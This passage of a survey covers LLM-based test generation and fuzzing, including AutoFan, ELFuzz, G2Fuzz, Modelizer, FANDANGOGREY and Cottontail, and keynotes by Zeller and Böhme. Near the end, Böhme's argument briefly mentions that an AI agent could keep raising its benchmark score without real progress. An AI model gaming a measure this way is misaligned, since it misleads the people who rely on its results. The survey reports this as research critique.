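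AutoFan is weakest at extracting constraints. It found 10 of the 12 POP3 constraints that concern a single field, but no constraints in the other protocols. It found none of the eight that link one field or message to another. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues explain that RFCs list commands explicitly but scatter such rules through their prose. A stronger model might do much better. For now, an AutoFan grammar can detect a reply that is malformed or out of order, but hardly ever one that is well formed but has the wrong content, such as a greeting with the wrong host name.

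The team also asked the LLM to write the POP3 grammar without the RFC. In 15 attempts with three kinds of prompt, it never produced a grammar that ran. So this model needed the RFC, but the experiment does not show that the six steps were necessary, because no attempt included the whole RFC in a single prompt.

### When the model misreads the standard

The generator and the oracle come from the same specification, so a single misreading affects both. For example, a server must send back the payload of a heartbeat message unchanged. If an LLM wrote instead that the reply must contain as many bytes as the request's length field states, ordinary testing would never expose the mistake, because a correct server satisfies both rules for valid requests. A tester who negated the request's length constraint would then trigger Heartbleed, and the oracle would accept the leaked memory.

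AutoFan's checks on the forms would not catch a wrong rule that is correctly formatted and has a source paragraph. Running the grammar against a server exposes commands that the server rejects, but not overly narrow rules or missing constraints on replies.

The repair step is also risky because it changes the specification to fit the server. If the server has a bug, the repaired specification may treat the bug as correct. AutoFan's POP3 grammar requires message numbers between 1 and 8. POP3 has no such limit, and eight is presumably the number of messages in the test mailbox. Without the repair step, AutoFan found 31 of the 58 server message types instead of 44, while the figure for client messages barely changed. Much of the grammars' description of replies may therefore come from the servers rather than the standards.

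Liu and Chakraborty's team acknowledges this danger. They check each repair against the RFC text, but they did not measure how often a repair departs from it. They say the specification is for testing further implementations, but in their evaluation they used one server per protocol for both repair and testing, and they report no bugs found.

Comparing several implementations would help, because the verdict would no longer depend on one reading of the standard. *CornerCase* (2026) describes a system in which an LLM extracts constraints from an RFC and generates tests close to their limits. The system then runs the tests on several implementations and looks for differences. But this method misses any bug that the implementations share, as Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out. They give an example from Babel, a routing protocol with the same bug in several implementations. A correct written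 specification can catch a shared bug, so the two methods complement each other.

### The case for two stages

Liu and Chakraborty's team give four reasons for putting a specification between the LLM and the tests. The first is that people can inspect the specification and trace it to the original text. The team promises that it can be traced to individual sentences, but the pipeline records only sections and paragraphs. The expert's grammars run from 295 to 676 lines, short enough for a person to read. Nobody measured how long a review takes or how many errors a reviewer finds, and missing constraints are hard to spot because the reviewer has no text to check.

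By design, generating tests no longer needs an LLM, so testing takes little compute and is repeatable. The third advantage is that people can review, version and refine the specification. For AutoFan this is almost necessary, because somebody has to add the constraints. AutoFan also saves only limited time, since the expert needed just 3.5 to 14 hours to write each grammar from scratch. A company with hundreds of protocols and few people who can write grammars would save more.

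Pairs of prose and specifications could train later models to translate one into the other directly. The team has five protocols so far and has not tried this. If the pairs come from AutoFan without correction, a model trained on them will mostly learn to leave out constraints.

### Letting the model write a generator instead

An LLM can also write the generator itself as an ordinary Python program. The program needs no LLM during testing either, and people can read and version it like any other code.

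*ELFuzz* (Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin, 2025) evolves such programs with CodeLlama-13B, a small open model. It begins with a program that prints random text. In each of 50 rounds, the LLM produces 200 variants by rewriting some lines, completing a truncated program or joining two programs. ELFuzz runs each variant on the software under test and keeps the ten that together cover the most code. A variant that covers little code can therefore survive if no other variant covers that code. When Chen and colleagues instead kept the ten variants with the highest individual coverage, the final coverage fell by up to 62.5%.

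Chen and colleagues tested ELFuzz on seven programs, including SQLite and the Python interpreter. The baselines were Grammarinator and ISLa with hand-written grammars, ISLa with an automatically mined constraint, and GLADE, which learns grammars from samples. Each tool generated inputs for ten minutes, and AFL++ then mutated them for 24 hours. ELFuzz's inputs covered the most code on all seven programs. Their lead was largest on the logic solver cvc5, at 434.8% over the runner-up. After 24 hours of mutation, the lead had mostly disappeared on JSON and regular expressions but remained large on SQLite, cvc5 and the image library librsvg. The researchers also put old bugs back into three of the programs. On SQLite, ELFuzz's inputs led to 216.7% more of these bugs than GLADE's. In a separate 14-day run, the researchers found five new bugs in cvc5.

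These are strong results for generated code, but they are not a fair test of Zeller's approach. ISLa used only one mined constraint per format, though a tester would write several, and FANDANGO was not among the baselines. ELFuzz had also spent up to two and a half days adapting to each program's code before the timed comparison began. Its generators still missed some features, such as Python's `match` statement, and Chen and colleagues expect trouble with binary formats and with software that was not in the model's training data.

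*Low-Cost and Comprehensive Non-textual Input Fuzzing with LLM-Synthesized Input Generators* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents G2Fuzz, which handles binary formats. G2Fuzz gives the LLM only the name of a format, such as TIFF. The LLM lists the format's features and writes a Python script for each, usually with an existing library that can save files in that format. If a script fails, the LLM gets the error message and tries again. AFL++ mutates the files the scripts produce, and when it stops reaching new code, the LLM adds more features to the scripts.

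On ten programs, G2Fuzz with GPT-4 covered 59,642 branches in total, against 44,205 for the best version of AFL++ alone. About four fifths of that gain came from one program, the video tool ffmpeg. G2Fuzz also found 143 distinct bugs, against 111. A day of fuzzing cost less than $13 in model fees with GPT-4 and less than $0.20 with GPT-3.5.

Zhang and colleagues also compared G2Fuzz with FormatFuzzer, an earlier tool from Zeller's group that generates binary files from a format specification. G2Fuzz covered more lines on all five programs where both tools ran, and more than twice as many on four of them. FormatFuzzer had no specification for PDF, TIFF or FLV, and adapting one for a complex format such as MP4 can take over a week. G2Fuzz depends on what the Python libraries can write. It did worse than a rival when tested with zip files on the archive program 7-Zip. Zhang and colleagues attribute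 this to the limits of the zip libraries.

Newer agents can work from the software's source code. In *Fuzzing with Agents?*, Vikram and Padhye (2026) gave a coding agent built on Anthropic's Claude a terminal and the code of seven Java libraries. The agent's generators covered more branches than human-written ones on six of the seven libraries, and the difference was statistically significant on four. Adding coverage-guided mutation typically improved the result by less than 3%. By reading the code, the agent can find the rules that a constraint would have to express, for example that a compiler checks overridden methods only if one class inherits from another.

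The Fandango FAQ gives the same reason for writing a specification instead of a program that Zeller gave his audience in 2023, which is that a specification can parse inputs as well as produce them. It adds that FANDANGO solves constraints and varies the inputs. How much parsing matters depends on the oracle. ELFuzz and G2Fuzz look for crashes, which requires no parsing, and the evidence favours generated programs for that purpose. Checking whether a server's reply is correct requires parsing. An LLM could write a separate checker, but the generator and the checker might then implement the protocol differently, and somebody would have to review both.

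A specification is also shorter than a program. Liggesmeyer and his co-authors needed 12 grammar rules to specify logging in to an FTP server. The shortest Python program they could write for just a failed login took 31 lines, handled only the client's side and barely checked the replies. An LLM can write 31 lines as easily as 12, so the shorter length now mostly helps the person reading the specification.

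### Personalized fuzzing

A constraint can also express what a particular tester wants to try. In his April 2025 keynote, *Personalized Fuzzing*, Zeller gives the example of a credit card field that takes its values from a Python library of realistic fake data. A short 2025 paper with the same main title applies the idea to a satellite navigation module. The keynote's abstract mentions only the testers' own knowledge. In the later abstract of *Language-Based Software Testing*, Zeller adds the knowledge of LLMs but doesn't explain how testers would incorporate it.

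The plans for AutoFan suggest one way. Liu and Chakraborty's team want programmers to be able to ask in plain language for a component to be tested at two millivolts, and have a model turn the request into a constraint. AutoFan's record with constraints is poor, but translating one request is easier than finding rules scattered through a hundred pages of prose, and the tester can check the resulting line of Python against the request. In the Cleverest experiments, an LLM often turned a developer's one-sentence description of a code change into an input that exercised the change. Here it would write a constraint instead, and FANDANGO could generate thousands of different inputs that satisfy it.

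## AI systems that learn about programs by running experiments

AutoFan stops using its language model once the specification is ready. In the May keynote *The power of experimentation*, Zeller (2026) sketches AI systems that would learn from the test runs themselves. He argues that today's coding assistants only observe, learning common sequences of tokens from millions of code examples and adapting them to a new context. He sees two problems with this: the supply of code is limited, and LLMs do not excel at predicting from a program's text what a concrete run will do.

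The systems Zeller has in mind would run a program on huge numbers of inputs, change its code and run it again, until they can predict the effects of inputs and code changes. They could then find an input or code change that produces a desired effect. He thinks such "super coders" may become far more competent than the most experienced programmers. The idea behind this forecast is older than LLMs. Zeller (2005) argued that programs had become as complex as natural phenomena and researchers should study them with the methods of natural science, above all experiments.

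### Searching for a way past authorization

Zeller's example of a question for such a system is "Is there an input that bypasses authorization, and which is it?" Suppose a web server should show an invoice only to the customer it belongs to. A system that learns by experiment has to send the server many requests and compare the replies. Random bytes would teach it only how the server rejects malformed requests. Recorded traffic would consist almost entirely of customers opening their own invoices.

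A test generator can supply the missing cases. With a grammar and constraints, it can produce valid requests in which the customer does not own the invoice. It can also produce pairs of requests that differ in a single field, which isolates that field's effect. The specification also has to provide the oracle, through a rule that the server must refuse requests for invoices the customer does not own. Without that rule, a system could learn to predict every reply and still not recognize a bypass.

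### Modelizer: a neural network that imitates one program

In *Learning Program Behavioral Models from Synthesized Input-Output Pairs*, Mammadov, Klakow, Zeller and colleagues (2024) present Modelizer, which learns to predict a program's output from its input. For Pandoc, a tool that converts Markdown documents to HTML, it learns to predict the HTML from the Markdown.

1. A grammar fuzzer generates up to a million different Markdown documents. They contain placeholders such as `TEXT_1` and `URL_1` instead of real words and addresses, because Pandoc treats all words alike.
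2. Modelizer runs Pandoc on each document and saves the HTML.
3. It splits inputs and outputs into tokens and trains a small translation network to turn the one into the other.
4. It trains a second network on the same pairs in the opposite direction, to predict the input behind a given output.
5. To check a predicted input, it can run Pandoc on it and compare the result with the output it wanted.

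The networks have between 2.8 and 10.3 million parameters, and training one on 250,000 pairs took up to twelve hours on a gaming graphics card. Mammadov and colleagues tested Modelizer on four conversion tools. The table shows the share of outputs that the networks predicted exactly for some of the conversions. The figures within a row come from training sets of different sizes. KQL is a Microsoft query language, and the last three formats are notations for mathematics.

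| Conversion | Generated inputs | Real inputs | Real inputs, after training on ten real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown → HTML | 98.7% | 51.7% | 90.6% |
| HTML → Markdown (reverse) | 99.3% | 55.8% | 93.3% |
| SQL → KQL | 99.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% |
| LaTeX → AsciiMath | 99.8% | 0.0% | 35.7% |
| MathML → LaTeX | 93.3% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

The drop on real inputs is the most informative result. The networks learned how each program treats the inputs that the generator produces. Real MathML formulas averaged 151 tokens and generated ones 48, and the grammar lacked many notations that real formulas use. Ten real examples were enough to repair the Markdown and SQL networks, but not the MathML one. A system that learns from experiments therefore depends heavily on its test generator. Failed predictions can also reveal gaps in the specification. Pandoc accepts more syntax than the Markdown standard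 the team had used for its grammar, and accuracy rose once they added the extra syntax.

Modelizer is still far from being able to answer the authorization question. All four programs are stateless, so the same input always gives the same output, while the invoice server's reply depends on who has logged in and on stored accounts. Placeholders would hide the names that an authorization check compares. Modelizer also varies only the inputs, not the code.

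### Execution goals in FANDANGO

Finding an input that has a wanted effect does not require a learned model. Bettscheider (2025), in *Input Grammars in Practice*, a dissertation that Zeller supervised, adds goals about the program's execution to FANDANGO. He developed this version, FANDANGOGREY, with Marius Smytzek. A tester who wants short inputs that keep a program busy for a long time writes:

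```
len(str(<start>)) <= 60
maximizing DynamicAnalysis(<start>).ExecutionPathLength()
```

The constraint in the first line is mandatory. FANDANGOGREY first evolves inputs until they meet all such constraints, then runs the program on them and evolves them further towards the goal. Nobody knows in advance how long the longest run could be, so it scores each input against earlier ones. If *p* is the share of earlier values that are no higher than the new one, the score is

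e^(10(*p* − 1)).

An input that beats 90% of its predecessors scores 0.37, while one that beats half of them scores 0.007, so the scoring strongly favours the best candidates.

Bettscheider tested the specification alone, execution feedback alone, and the two combined, in ten one-hour runs each. On the graph-drawing program graphviz, the combination found inputs that took about ten times as long to process as those found with the specification alone. On lunasvg, an image library, it found one input that crashed the program and another that kept it running for more than 15 hours. On the XML library libxml2, feedback alone found the inputs that took longest to process, because malformed documents trigger slow error handling that valid ones avoid.

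Another experiment is closer to the authorization question. A small program reads a JSON file and checks for seven keys one after another, and the goal is to reach the code behind the last check. Combining feedback with the specification reached that code within six hours in seven of ten runs. Feedback alone made no progress, and the specification alone got through the first two keys in a single run. For the invoice server, a tester could require that the customer is not the owner and have FANDANGOGREY get as close as possible to the line that sends the invoice.

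Bettscheider did not compare FANDANGOGREY with other fuzzers. The tool is slow because it runs in Python, and it does not build a model that could predict what the tested program will do next time. Searching for one goal produces some inputs but little knowledge that would help with a different goal.

### Coding agents that already experiment

Zeller's description of LLMs as mere observers fits only the first stage of their training. Developers also train coding models by having them write programs, testing those programs and reinforcing what passes. Execution records can also serve as training data, as in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026). A limited supply of human-written code is therefore less of an obstacle than he suggests, because computers can keep producing new runs.

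Mammadov and colleagues have some evidence that LLMs predict executions badly. They asked two 7-billion-parameter models, CodeLlama and CodeGemma, to act as converters. Given only the Markdown heading `## BarkProcessor`, CodeLlama began to write a C# file. Both models got less than 1% of the outputs exactly right in every conversion. After fine-tuning on 10,000 pairs, the best result was 15.9%. But these models were small, compressed to save memory, and far weaker than those of late 2026.

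An agent can also avoid the problem by running Pandoc instead of predicting what it would do. Coding agents routinely run programs, read the errors, change the code and try again. The agent that Vikram and Padhye tested had a terminal and wrote better input generators than people did for most of the libraries in their study. Such agents already experiment on both inputs and code, as Zeller proposes, but they usually do only a few runs for the task at hand. They do not run a program a million times to build a lasting model of it. It is unclear whether such a model would be worth building, because the program itself is usually available and running it shows exactly what it outputs. A model would be useful mainly when runs are slow or expensive, or for finding an input that produces a given effect.

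### Language models inside symbolic execution

Concolic execution already works backwards in this way. It runs a program on a concrete input, records the condition at each branch, reverses one of the conditions and uses a solver such as Z3 to find an input that takes the other path. The solver doesn't take the input format into account. *Large Language Model-Driven Concolic Execution for Highly Structured Test Input Generation* (Tu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a JavaScript parser, where a condition requires one character of `return` to have a character code no lower than that of the digit 9. Z3 uses 9, which produces `r9turn`. Across four libraries, between 85.3% and 99.9% of Z3's inputs failed to parse.

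Their tool, Cottontail, gives the condition to an LLM instead. The LLM fills in the missing character, here an `e`, so that the condition holds, and then completes the text, at any length, so that it parses. A separate validator checks the answers and has wrong ones refined. On eight libraries for XML, SQL, JavaScript and JSON, Cottontail covered about 14% more lines than either of two conventional concolic tools, and it found six new vulnerabilities. The LLM replaces the grammar used in ISLa, so nobody has to write one, but the syntax is only as reliable as the LLM's knowledge of the format.

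Other designs from 2026 give the LLM a smaller role. *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* (2026) relies mainly on the solver, on the grounds that LLMs struggle to track precise conditions across many functions. The LLM writes small pieces of helper code for the computations the solver can't handle. *NEUROTESTGEN* (2026) sends numerical conditions to a solver and semantically complex ones to an LLM guided by a verifier. These designs fit Zeller's view that LLMs are weak at following executions, and they use a solver to compensate. They can find an input that reaches a given place in the code without first learning how the whole program behaves.

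### Proving that no such input exists

An experiment can prove that a bypass exists by finding an input that triggers it, but even a million failed attempts do not prove that there is none. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. For a library for RISC-V chips, the proofs establish that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, which no amount of fuzzing could establish. Such work used to be extremely slow, and the proof for the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

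Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that an unreliable LLM is good enough for this job because a small, verified proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the LLM tries again. Zeller wants the same division of labour in testing, where a model proposes and a conventional program checks. The amount of human help needed has varied. In an earlier trial, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Claude Code completed many complex proof steps by itself but still needed an expert as a "project manager".

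A proof about authorization would need more preparation than one about memory errors. "No memory error" means much the same in every C program, but somebody must write down who may see which invoice before anyone can prove "no unauthorized access." In 2005, Zeller raised the objection to deduction that a program can satisfy its specification and still go wrong, because the specification is wrong or the proof leaves out something that matters. For example, a configuration file might turn off the invoice server's flawless access check. Experiments on the running server could reveal that, so proofs replace only part of what he proposes.

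Demand for both is likely to grow. Cadar (2026), in *Testing and Analysis in the AI Era*, argues that people cannot review code as fast as AI writes it, which makes fuzzing, symbolic execution and formal verification critical safeguards. His group is working on a concolic executor built around an AI agent.

### Should researchers experiment less?

In April 2026, a month before the keynote, Zeller accepted the IEEE Computer Society's Harlan D. Mills Award with a talk that seems to take the opposite position. Its title, *Should Computer Scientists Experiment Less?*, reverses the title of Tichy's article *Should Computer Scientists Experiment More?* (1998). Tichy argued that only experiments test theories and that computer science might dry up without them.

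Zeller complains that evaluations began as a filter for quality and became a competition for better benchmark numbers. He predicts that AI agents will soon run that competition themselves and could write and review the papers too. He would leave experiments to the agents and have researchers concentrate on creativity, abstraction and normativity (judging how things ought to be). In an interview with Michely (2026), *I have high standards when it comes to coolness*, he similarly says that academia rewards numerous mainstream papers over unusual work that takes years to gain acceptance.

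The two talks are compatible because both have machines run the experiments. An agent can find out that the server shows invoices to the customer's accountant, but people have to decide whether it should. This suggests that people should contribute through specifications, which record such decisions. That is an inference from the two talks, but it is consistent with Zeller's other proposals.

Agents can still run bad experiments. In *Adversarial Benchmarking*, a 2026 keynote, Böhme argues that a better score often fails to show progress on the underlying problem. Developers who test every change on the same benchmark end up fitting their tool to it. The measure may also be misleading. In one of his studies, the fuzzer with the best code coverage could be the worst at finding bugs. Counting bugs instead is not a simple solution, because bugs are rare and the counts are noisy. Coverage on one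 set of programs often predicted how fuzzers would rank by bugs found on another set better than bug counts did.

Sometimes the task itself makes no sense. Böhme and his colleagues examined functions from three datasets that researchers use to train vulnerability detectors, and found that nobody could tell from a function alone whether it made the program vulnerable. An agent could keep raising its score on such a dataset without getting better at finding vulnerabilities.

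Böhme wants researchers to look for the conditions under which their own tools fail, as testers do with software, and to publish a map of where each tool works best. He cites Zeller's award talk as a sign that machines could soon automate this search. Zeller would have researchers step back from experiments, but Böhme thinks the research community is responsible for testing its own claims critically.

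Bettscheider's dissertation shows why people need to keep checking evaluation measures. He found that the usual test of a mined grammar, which uses 1,000 random inputs, favours short inputs, and he replaced it with a method that systematically covers combinations of grammar rules. When he re-evaluated grammars from five earlier approaches, some of their scores fell considerably. The figures for his own tool, STALAGMITE, come from the same kind of random sample, so they may also be too high.
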